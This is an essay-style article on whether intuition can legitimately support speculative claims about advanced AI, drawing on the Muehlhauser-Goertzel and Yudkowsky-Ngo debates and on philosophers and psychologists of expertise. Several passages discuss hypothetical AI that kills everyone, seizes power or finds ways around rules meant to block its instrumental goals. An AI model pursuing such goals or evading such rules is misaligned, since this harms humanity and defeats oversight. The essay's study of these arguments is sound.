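# Does intuition have a legitimate role in evaluating speculative claims about the long-term future of intelligence?

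## What intuition is, and the 2012 exchange that posed the question

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without reasoning the person can report. People act on intuitions all day, mostly without trouble, but it is harder to say whether they can legitimately rely on them when judging claims about the long-term future of intelligence. Since the late 1990s, a small circle of researchers and writers has argued about what will happen if engineers build advanced AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability in most intellectual work. Some expect it to kill everyone, while others expect it to cure ageing and end scarcity. These claims are speculative, meaning that no present observation can settle them, yet many people on both sides hold their views more firmly than their written arguments support. Their additional confidence seems to rest on intuition.

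The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his example, a woman known for her cooking tells friends how long to leave a dish in the oven, then says she has no rules for this and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience. Simon thinks she has described the mechanism correctly. A cue in the situation gives her access to information in memory, and that information is the answer. People recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to list the features of the face well enough for a stranger to recognise them too. In computer models of expertise, Simon represented this process as a large stock of if-then pairs, in which a matching condition brings up the relevant fact or action.

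On this account, intuition and analysis are compatible. A chess master calculates many moves ahead in a tournament but relies almost entirely on recognition when playing many weaker opponents at once. Simon estimates that the master plays only slightly worse this way.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse Simon's definition, even though Kahneman spent his career documenting faulty intuitions and Klein spent his documenting good ones. One of their examples comes from neonatal intensive care. Some nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked how, the nurses at first could not explain. They had tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. The researchers then had the nurses recount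 particular incidents and identified a range of cues from their accounts. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues were used to teach new staff.

A step-by-step argument consists of stated premises and inferences that another person can check one at a time. The nurses' knowledge began as intuition and was later put, at least partly, into that form. But it had earned trust before anyone wrote the cues down, because blood tests kept confirming the nurses' judgements. Unexplained judgements are usually shown to be reliable in this way, by checking them against results.

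Simon's account describes skilled intuition, but an unskilled guess can feel the same from the inside. When people are told that a student read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her final grade average, most immediately think of a grade about as impressive as the early reading, although early reading predicts grades poorly. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't distinguish such guesses from expert intuitions by how they feel, and that trust in an intuition has to depend on the setting and on what the judge has had the chance to learn from it.

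### The exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel

Between January and May 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel debated their disagreements about advanced AI in writing. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly machines with the breadth of human intelligence. Goertzel chaired Novamente, an AGI company, and was developing OpenCog, an AGI design that was, by Goertzel's estimate, perhaps half implemented. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed at the start of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* that AGI was likely within the century, that it could be an existential risk, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

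They disagreed about what Goertzel called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly is almost certain to kill all humans. Goertzel had been asking for the argument for years. When Anna Salamon of the Institute presented the idea to a class at Rutgers University in 2010, he asked for her reasons. By his account, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly to humans. Goertzel objected that nobody proposes to build a random mind; the plan was to give a roughly human-like mind friendly-looking goals and raise it with care. He says Salamon then fell back on arguing that the risk was not zero and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. Almost nobody would dispute that, but it is a much weaker claim than that such an AGI is almost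 certain to kill everyone.

So Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, produce a rigorous argument for it, or say that it was a shared intuition for which no rigorous argument yet existed. Muehlhauser candidly replied that the idea was commonly held at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up arguments for it, or for whatever he ended up believing after trying to formalise them.

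Muehlhauser gave Goertzel the last word in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), and Goertzel used it to say that both sides had strong intuitions and weaker arguments for them. "In my case just like yours," he wrote, "reason is far weaker than intuition." As he saw it, the Institute's people had a strong intuition that advanced AI would be fatal, but they could argue only that "superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone". They also had a strong intuition that intelligent systems would converge on certain goals, but their argument was only about goals that suit a "wide range" of such systems. Goertzel himself had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and, if people raised it properly, would turn out benevolent, but he could fully argue only that it seemed plausible that OpenCog might do so.

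This is an admission against interest, so it deserves belief as a description of his own case, but it is incomplete as a description of the other side. Muehlhauser had argued for a strong conclusion, that an AI vastly better than humans at steering the world towards its preferences will almost certainly steer it somewhere humans do not want, because what humans want is complex and fragile. Goertzel objected to the premise, not the inference. He said he had no confidence that "optimizing" would be a useful description of anything such a mind did. An argument can therefore fall short of its author's conviction either by reaching a weaker conclusion than the author believes, or by reaching the full conclusion from a premise that only people with the author's intuitions will grant.

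Goertzel also distinguished trying something from stopping other people from trying it. He argued that a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, since it may interest others enough to develop their own, but that banning someone else's work takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. He is probably right about the politics, but this has no bearing on which intuition is true. If the Institute's fear is correct, the people who merely "try" are taking a risk on everyone's behalf.

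Five days after the second part appeared, a contributor to the forum LessWrong quoted the closing remark in a post titled *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* The contributor asked what participants in such a disagreement should make of it, and what bystanders with perhaps no strong intuitions of their own should make of it, and tentatively suggested adjusting each side's intuitions for their likely reliability.

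The dispute has changed less than the technology. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known thinker, and Nate Soares made their case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel repeated the earlier complaint almost unchanged, that Yudkowsky and Soares had slid from saying that AGI might kill everyone to saying that it almost certainly will. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of an AI company, granted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical statement of the case, but they did not find the evidence that its title had led them to expect. Goertzel was by then building a different system, Hyperon. He was still confident about raising such a machine well, but he conceded that nothing could guarantee a good outcome.

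### Five jobs an intuition can do

"Relying on intuition" covers several practices, and somebody can reasonably accept one of them and refuse another.

Hardly anyone objects to using intuition to suggest hypotheses. The nurse suspects an infection and the laboratory runs a test; Goertzel has a hunch about a design and tries to build it. The test result or the working machine then justifies the idea, and it no longer matters where the idea came from.

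Intuition can also fill a gap in an argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. In the second part of the dialogue, Goertzel accepted the first claim but questioned whether the second followed. A wide range need not include nearly all cases, and the AI that engineers actually build might fall outside it. Muehlhauser answered that any system able to make plans would discover these intermediate goals for itself and would find its way around rules meant to block them. His answer narrows the gap but doesn't close it for someone who doubts, as Goertzel did, that a real intelligent system would run strictly on explicit goals. To accept Bostrom's conclusion, such a reader has to rely on an intuition about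 how typical the AI in question would be.

People also use intuition to weigh considerations together. Suppose a reader accepts both Salamon's point about random minds and Goertzel's reply that nobody will build one, has some hope that a good upbringing would help, and worries about rival builders rushing. No formula turns that list into a probability, so the reader judges it as a whole and ends up more or less afraid, much as a chess grandmaster judges a line of play promising or fruitless. Two careful people could agree on every item and still differ widely in how afraid they are.

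People sometimes use intuition to reject a scenario or a number. The stock example in the dialogue was a hugely intelligent machine whose goal was to rearrange every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel had a strong intuition that a real system would drift away from such a stupid goal, and he rejected the scenario while admitting that he had no rigorous argument. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Goertzel said he did not know how to calculate the chance of a civilisational catastrophe by 2100, but said in the same answer that 0.0001% "feels wrong".

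Finally, an intuition can serve as evidence on its own, without a supporting argument. In the Slate Star Codex post *The Craft And The Codex*, for example, somebody who has spent years looking into scientific controversies might say that they have fairly good though "illegible" intuitions about when science can be wrong, and that homeopathy is not one of those times. The listener has no premises to inspect, only the speaker's history to go on. The post's remedy is to look at many complicated cases and check back once somebody has solved them.

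The dispute about advanced AI is almost entirely about four uses of intuition, namely gap-filling, weighing, vetoing and standing alone. In each, the conclusion depends at least partly on the intuition, and no later test removes that dependence. The four uses require different amounts of trust. When an intuition fills a gap, the surrounding argument at least shows where the intuition enters and what it has to supply, so a critic knows what to challenge.

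### Why these claims are hard to check

Two ordinary tools for checking a judgement fail or nearly fail here. One is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in past cases of the same kind. If three in every hundred infants on a ward develop an infection, a nurse who suspects it in half of them probably suspects it too often. Advanced AI has no past cases, so people looking for the nearest substitute have to decide whether it most resembles a new technology, a new species, a more capable rival society, or something else. Each choice gives a different base rate, and choosing between them also takes judgement.

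The other tool is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so one event is not enough. A person who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 90% and a person who puts it at 5% have each made a single forecast about something that happens once or never, and if it happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Good calibration on other questions may be some guide, if the skill carries over.

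Vague wording and conditional forecasts add to the difficulty. A claim that something "might plausibly" happen is compatible with nearly any outcome. Around 2007 Goertzel gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that this had been about a decade early, Goertzel replied that the species had not really tried. He may well be right, since the money and talent came only later, but a forecast with that condition is very hard to prove wrong. Present-day systems provide only indirect evidence. Goertzel takes the fact that training can shape the behaviour of language models as a hint that machines can learn values, but someone who expects trouble to begin only when an AI is powerful enough to get its way can accept that fact without being reassured.

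People have responded to this predicament in four main ways. Some hold that expert intuition, formed by long practice in the relevant field, can justify a conclusion about advanced AI that nobody can establish step by step. Others, following Kahneman and Klein, would trust an intuition only if the person had received clear feedback on many similar judgements, so they would not trust one here. A third group, whose view is close to the proposal in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, treats each intuition as weak evidence and weights it by how reliable its holder is likely to be. A fourth group thinks the claims support no definite probability, however one arrives at it. When Shapira pressed Goertzel for his own probability of doom, for example, Goertzel said there was no rational way to estimate it and offered π percent.

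## The case that expert intuition can justify a conclusion

Someone who holds the first of the four positions would say that Goertzel's remark that reason was far weaker than intuition describes most experts in most fields, even if it sounds like a confession. Experts often believe things more firmly than their written arguments support, and they are often right to, because a written argument contains only the knowledge they have managed to put into words. The best-known defences of this idea come from Michael Polanyi, Pierre Duhem, Thomas Kuhn and Charles Sanders Peirce, who were all writing about science. None of them set out to defend predictions about advanced AI, so anyone who uses their arguments for that purpose has to check that they still apply.

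### What experts cannot put into words

Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, took perception as the model for scientific judgement. People who move a hand in front of their eyes see one hand of constant size and colour, although the image in the eye keeps changing. They do this by combining many clues, some at the edge of the visual field and some in the eye muscles, without attending to any of them. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, points out that if they look at a finger through a pinhole, which hides the surroundings, the finger seems to swell as it comes nearer.

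He thought that scientists see patterns in nature by the same process, after longer training. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers cannot put into words what to look for, and neither can the students who eventually learn to see it. Even when the rule behind a skill is known, it may not help someone who needs the skill. For example, a beginner who memorised how cyclists balance would still fall off. Cyclists steer towards the side on which the bicycle is tipping, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance.

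Polanyi also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables had preceded the shocks. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it.

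Polanyi concluded from cases like these that scientific intuition is "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right", and claimed no more for it. But he also held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because people rely on tacit knowledge to understand and apply any explicit statement. Someone who has memorized a driving manual, for example, still has to recognize the pedals it describes. If he is right, no argument can be made fully explicit, since a reader who checks a step has to see that it follows and cannot spell out everything involved in seeing it.

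That seems correct, but it helps the parties in the AI dispute less than they might hope. Nearly all competent readers share the tacit skill used to check a proof, which is why they agree about the result. But Goertzel's confidence in OpenCog rested on a sense of the design that many other AI researchers did not share.

### Choosing when the data do not decide

The French physicist Duhem reached a similar view by asking what physicists do when an experiment contradicts their prediction. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he observed that a prediction always depends on many hypotheses at once, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a falling weight does not accelerate quite uniformly. A physicist can reject the accepted mechanics or blame air resistance, and logic permits either choice. Almost everyone blames air resistance, which is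 sensible because the alternative is to discard a large theory that works. But the same habit can also preserve an error. For thousands of years, people were certain that light travels in straight lines. Physicists attributed the diffraction effects that Grimaldi had observed to some source of error, until they finally dropped the law and rebuilt optics without it.

According to Duhem, physicists use "good sense" to decide when to amend a theory and when to rebuild it. Good sense consists of "reasons which reason does not know". His example is the quarrel between Biot, who kept amending the theory that light consists of emitted particles, and Fresnel, who produced repeated experiments in favour of waves. Biot gave up the particle theory when Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water. He could have kept adding corrections without contradicting himself, but by then it would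 have been unreasonable.

Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and does not become clear to everyone at the same time, so each camp in a long quarrel claims to have it. He added that vanity and self-interest distort it, and that a physicist tends to be too lenient with his own system and too harsh with other people's. By that standard, neither side of the 2012 exchange was well placed to judge, since Goertzel chaired an AGI company and Muehlhauser ran an organisation centred on the danger of AGI.

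Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. Scientists share these criteria but can legitimately apply them differently, and the criteria often conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler drastically revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Calculating a planet's position with it took as much work as before, but it was simpler in that it needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad features of planetary motion, while Ptolemy's system needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared about this kind of simplicity, which was not the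 kind that came most naturally to working astronomers.

Kepler is probably the best historical example for this position. He backed a theory before the evidence favoured it, though no rule required him to, and the improvements in accuracy came only because he did. Kuhn concluded that the criteria for choosing between theories work as values, which guide a choice without dictating it. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects to the word "values" because two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Whether advanced AI would kill everyone is a question of fact, so a disagreement about it cannot be left as a difference in values. Kuhn's account is also difficult to use in defence of a lone expert. When the criteria failed to settle a choice, he proposed trusting the collective judgement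 of the trained scientific community, and people who study advanced AI have no collective judgement on whether it would be fatal.

### Peirce's instinct for guessing

Peirce, an American logician and scientist, asked how people arrive at true theories. In the essay *Guessing*, published in 1929 after his death, he estimated that a being with unlimited imagination could propose at least a million million explanations for any phenomenon. Nobody would find the right one by luck, yet Galileo and others found theirs after few wrong attempts. Peirce's explanation, which he admitted was itself a surmise, was that the human mind developed under the influence of the laws of nature and therefore "naturally thinks somewhat after nature's pattern".

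*Peircean abduction* makes clear that Peirce thought the instinct for guessing correctly was fallible and claimed only that it does much better than chance. If a random guess had a one in a trillion chance of being right, a scientist who guessed right one time in a hundred would do ten billion times better than chance and still be wrong 99% of the time. Peirce's reasoning therefore supports taking a scientist's guesses seriously enough to test them, but not believing them. He also tied the instinct to the surroundings that shaped it, connecting it with finding food and reading the minds of fellow creatures. Neither obviously prepares people to judge minds that do not yet exist.

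Peirce illustrated this power with a story about himself. He had left a valuable watch in his cabin on a boat and returned to find it gone. He chatted with each of the boat's waiters, about twenty of them, but learned nothing that pointed to the thief. He decided that he had to name someone anyway, and within a minute he felt sure who it was. He told the Pinkerton detective agency that he had "no reason whatever" for his belief but was entirely confident of it. The agency's man, who knew about thieves, weighed the evidence and had a known crook followed instead. A pawnbroker later described the person who had brought in the watch, and it was the waiter Peirce had named.

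Peirce may have picked up some sign that he could not identify, as the subjects in the shock experiment did. But this was one success, at odds of about twenty to one, and Peirce himself chose to report it. He was also not the expert in the story. He questioned only the Black waiters and did not say why, so part of what felt like insight may have been prejudice.

### The argument and the premise it needs

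Together, these writers make roughly the following argument. Every argument rests at some point on premises that people accept without argument. Experts know more about their field than they can state. An expert's stated argument can therefore be weaker than the knowledge behind it, so the expert can be justified in holding a conclusion that nobody could establish step by step.

The opening premise is true, and it refutes the objection that a belief without a complete argument is always unjustified, since no belief would meet that standard. But it doesn't favour one intuition over another. It applies equally to Salamon's fear that an AGI would kill everyone and Goertzel's trust that people could raise one well. The premise about experts is well supported for people who read X-rays and for the neonatal nurses who sensed infections before blood tests detected them. Together, these premises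 imply that an expert *can* know more than their argument shows. To conclude that a particular expert does, we also need evidence that this person's judgement is reliable on this kind of question.

*Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism* (2017) describes a disagreement over whether Duhem's "good sense" can justify a physicist's choice of theory. Milena Ivanova holds that Duhem used good sense only to explain the choice after the fact, and that he thought belief in a theory was justified by its success in predicting new phenomena. Abrol Fairweather replies that if theories chosen by good sense have reliably gone on to gain new support, then being chosen by good sense is already evidence for a theory. The 2017 paper goes further and treats good sense as at least as basic a source of justification as successful prediction, provided it is part of the physicist's stable and reliable intellectual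 character.

Fairweather's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on a condition. In physics, a long record of predictions supports that condition, but people lack such a record in the dispute about advanced AI, and even the most generous of these readings requires a reliable judge. Reliability in one field also may not extend to neighbouring fields. Polanyi thought well about how scientists see and judge, yet in the same 1966 paper he held that people would rightly refuse to ascribe thought and feeling to a machine, however perfectly it copied the outward behaviour of a mind. He called his argument for this decisive, though he noted that other authors contested the view, and philosophers still do.

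### Hunches start inquiry and tests finish it

The usual objection to this line of thought is that it confuses how a scientist came by an idea with whether the evidence supports it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The first is a matter for psychology and the second for logic. An objector can accept everything that Polanyi and Peirce say about inspired guessing and still hold that we should believe a guess only when it passes a test.

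Polanyi (1962), in *The Unaccountable Element in Science*, denied that the division is so sharp. He held that tacit judgement is decisive "not only in the discovery, but in the very holding of scientific knowledge". One of Duhem's examples supports this. Pasteur expected rabbits injected with a certain substance to die. If one rabbit survives, somebody has to decide whether the idea is wrong or something went wrong with that rabbit. Duhem thought this decision required good sense, which had to weigh the matter as a court weighs conflicting evidence. A test therefore does not settle an inquiry by itself, and the objection in its simple form is mistaken.

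The objection to relying on intuition still applies to speculative claims. Pasteur could observe his rabbits and inoculate more, and Biot had Foucault's measurement. Both used their judgement to interpret existing evidence, and more evidence would correct a mistake. Someone judging what advanced AI will do has much less evidence to interpret, and a mistake may not be corrected in time.

History also tends to preserve the hunches that proved right. People remember Galileo's guesses because they were correct, and Kuhn remarks that without Kepler the work of Copernicus might have been forgotten. Scientific American's *Theoretical physics is pointless without experimental tests* recalls that even Einstein, celebrated for his guesses, was wrong about the fundamental nature of quantum mechanics and dismissed gravitational waves and black holes late in his career. To find out how reliable such people's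 intuitions are, one would need a list of all their hunches, made before anyone knew the outcomes. Mathematicians come closest to having such a list, because they publish conjectures.

A defender can fairly answer the charge of selection by saying that the case doesn't depend on great men, since thousands of ordinary doctors read X-rays and nobody selected them for having been right once. But these doctors get feedback, and the second position differs from this one mainly on whether expert intuition can be trusted without it.

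### When nobody can find a rival theory

According to string theory, minute strings underlie all of physics, but their effects are too small for any practicable particle detector to pick up. The theory's supporters trust it anyway, partly because nobody has found another theory that unifies the four fundamental forces. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved that trust of this kind can be rational under certain assumptions.

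Let T be the statement that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let F be the fact that scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative and found none. The theory itself does not predict F, so F cannot support it in the ordinary way. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through a third quantity, the unknown number of alternatives that would satisfy the same theoretical constraints and fit the same data. If there are few, scientists are more likely to come back from the search with nothing. If there are few, it is also more likely that the theory they already have is the right one. The proof assumes that F bears on T only by way of this number, and that the number is independent of how difficult the problem is, though *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version without the assumption of independence. Anyone who is not certain that the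 alternatives are infinite in number must then accept that

P(T | F) > P(T),

or in words, that the theory is more probable given the failed search than it was before.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many, and has a 90% chance of being right in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Its overall probability is then 50%. Suppose also that if there are many alternatives, scientists have an even chance of missing them all. A search that finds none then raises the theory's probability to about 63%. If the problem were so hard that scientists would miss them all 95% of the time, the same failed search would raise the probability only to 51%.

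Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search for alternatives may be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for present science than that the theory is right, and that scientists will estimate the probabilities differently. To narrow the range of estimates, they look at the research programme's record. If similar theories went on to pass their tests, alternatives in that area are probably scarce. Particle physicists had trusted the Higgs mechanism since the 1980s largely because they could find no other account of the data, and they detected the Higgs particle in 2012.

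The physicists Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, called this "moving the goalposts". They argued that belief in a theory should grow when observations support it, and that theorists were now letting it grow on theoretical grounds alone. "We cannot know that there are no alternative theories," they wrote, and listed compelling ideas that had misled researchers when data were scarce, including Ptolemy's astronomy, Lord Kelvin's account of atoms as vortices and Fred Hoyle's steady-state universe. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, replied that ordinary probability theory can handle the argument and that it requires no new scientific method.

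The two sides disagree partly over the word "confirmed". Dawid and colleagues count a theory as confirmed whenever its probability rises at all, while most people who hear that a theory has been confirmed take it to be settled. The theorem does not require anyone to know that there are no alternatives, so the complaint that we lack this knowledge does not refute it, though it does apply to anyone who concludes that a theory is probable merely because it has become more probable. Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the increase may be negligible. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Menon thought that a sizeable increase would require implausibly well-chosen starting probabilities, and Dawid replied that a successful research field can plausibly supply them. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015]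 no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof cannot persuade an empiricist who did not already accept that something other than observation can support a theory.

The no-alternatives argument does not apply to most claims about advanced AI, because they have many rivals. The Institute and Goertzel, for example, give competing accounts of what such a machine would do, and present data are too thin to rule out either. The argument fits a narrower claim better. Nobody has found a dependable way to make advanced AI safe, and a pessimist may take that as a sign that few ways exist. The failure may show only that the problem is too hard for present researchers, but this usual weakness matters less here than in physics, because that would also be bad news for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. Still, the argument requires a long and energetic search, and people must again judge whether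 a small field has searched long enough. Dawid and colleagues also warn that philosophical theories have no record of testing from which to estimate how strong the evidence from a failed search is, and the same is true of theories about advanced AI.

### Ngo asks Yudkowsky for a prediction

In a written chat in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned Yudkowsky about the source of his confidence. The transcript they published is the fullest record of someone defending a conclusion about advanced AI in Polanyi's manner. Yudkowsky's theory drew on expected utility. An expected-utility planner multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, and spends its resources accordingly. Yudkowsky held that any AI able to solve many novel problems would come to plan in roughly this way, and this was a large part of why he expected disaster.

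Ngo began with Yudkowsky's past mistake of putting great weight on AI that improves its own design. Engineers then built powerful systems without it, by training large neural networks with a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky conceded that he had focused on an interesting route to capability and missed a boring one, and that he could plausibly be wrong about other things in similar ways. But he maintained that his arguments about self-improvement were correct and that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that such an argument relies on an unstated premise, that nothing else will come along to make its subject less relevant, and that with this premise included the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

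When Ngo asked what utility meant for a human being, Yudkowsky said that to grasp the concept as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One might be to work out, a few dozen times, how to drain an agent of money when its choices supposedly break the rules of expected utility. Yudkowsky later said that much of what he knew came from long practice with deep generalisations, before he ever tried to argue for it, and that trying to convey its real source felt doomed.

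Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He said a deep theory should help explain unexpected things, and that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already have. He considered advance prediction nearly the only reliable protection against that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are so familiar that nobody gives it credit for them, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them from making money one way, they look for another. He said we have only two major examples of general problem-solvers to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and can either reason carefully about those or pretend to know nothing while relying on some other theory without admitting it. He pointed out that good political forecasters do well on murkier questions without an articulated theory. He also suspected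 Ngo of applying the standard selectively, since a rival essay on how fast AI would advance had made no detailed predictions either.

Yudkowsky is right that a lack of advance predictions does not oblige anyone to treat all outcomes as equally likely. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person can guess which way is north and set off, but should not walk as confidently as someone with a map. But when asked for the chance that some unforeseen development would save humanity, he put it below 10%, explaining that much of this reflected how unready people were to make use of one. That is a strong opinion to base on two examples and a theory fitted to them afterwards. Ngo denied that he was recommending helplessness and said only that Yudkowsky was ignoring a large warning sign.

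When pressed about the nearer future, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to see online companions holding impressively humanlike conversations, which people now have. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, though in a later comment he softened "expect" to something like a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Neither statement followed from expected utility, so neither result is much evidence for or against the theory.

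The appeal to homework is reasonable in principle, since learning to read an X-ray also takes more than a short argument. The exercises Yudkowsky described have answers, because the agent either loses its money or keeps it. But they give students practice in spotting inconsistent choices. Whether engineers will build a machine whose choices are consistent, and whether such a machine would pursue a ruinous goal, are separate questions, and nobody has yet been able to check the answers to them.

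## The case that intuition can be trusted only where experts get feedback

Yudkowsky had practised for years, but practice improves people's judgement only if they find out when they were wrong. This is the central idea in Kahneman and Klein's joint account of expert intuition. They had expected to disagree, because they started from very different evidence.

Klein's evidence came from firefighters. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied how commanders at a fire make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of a single plan, rather than narrowing the choice to two as Klein had expected. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no flaw. If they saw one, they changed the plan or turned to the next most plausible. They had learned from more than ten years of real and imagined fires to notice such things as the signs that a house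 was about to collapse.

Kahneman's evidence began with his own work in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in his judgments of individual candidates. He called this experience the illusion of validity.

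### Two conditions for skill

Kahneman and Klein concluded that both stories were typical of their settings. Skilled intuition develops only in a valid environment, where observable cues are stably related to outcomes. It also takes long practice with prompt, clear feedback on whether one's judgements were right.

A setting can meet one condition and fail the other. Kahneman heard how his candidates turned out, but an interview probably contains few signs of how someone will behave in battle, so he could learn little from the results. Conversely, a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding may well give signs before it falls, but firefighters have had no chance to learn them.

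A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn to recognise favourable bets and make money over time. It is harder for stock traders to learn which shares to buy, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

Kahneman and Klein also explain why confidence is a poor guide to skill. It often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so a few flimsy facts that repeat one another can make people very sure. A quick answer can also feel right even when it is easy to refute. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. About half the students at top American universities gave that answer, as did about 90% at some less selective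 ones, but adding up the prices shows that the ball must cost 5 cents. Stories about advanced AI seizing power or becoming wise and kind can also fit together very well, but nobody can check them with simple arithmetic.

### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) helped Kahneman make sense of his failure with the officer candidates. Meehl collected studies in which professionals and a simple formula had predicted the same outcomes. He counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the professionals or better, according to the passages copied in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

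The oldest of these studies, by the sociologist Burgess in 1928, used a crude formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that Burgess took 3,000 paroled Illinois prisoners and counted how many of 21 facts about each, including his crime, sentence and age, favored or weighed against success. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

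Meehl was careful not to overstate this result, because nearly all the studies concerned success in some kind of training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how good the clinicians were. But later research strengthened it. Grove and Meehl found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the professionals were clearly more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information used in the formula and more. Their experience and education made little or no difference to how they compared with it. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a modest gap, with statistical methods about 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies.

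Formulas can outperform professionals even without information about real outcomes, as Goldberg (1970) showed in *Man Versus Model of Man*. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated, from personality-test profiles, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best imitated that psychologist's ratings. He used no information about the patients' diagnoses to build these models, yet 86% of them matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When he built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

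The margin was small. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the diagnosis and 1 means perfect agreement, the average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. A formula based on the actual diagnoses scored 0.44, which is still far from accurate. Goldberg used an equation that shows where the difference between judge and model comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

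Here Re is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rs is how well the best such sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the agreement between these two sums, and C is the agreement between their errors. The model's accuracy is G × Re, because it always follows its own rule. With Goldberg's averages, that is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The judge follows the same rule less consistently (Rs is 0.77), which reduces 0.31 to 0.24, and the second half of the equation adds back about 0.05. The total matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding.

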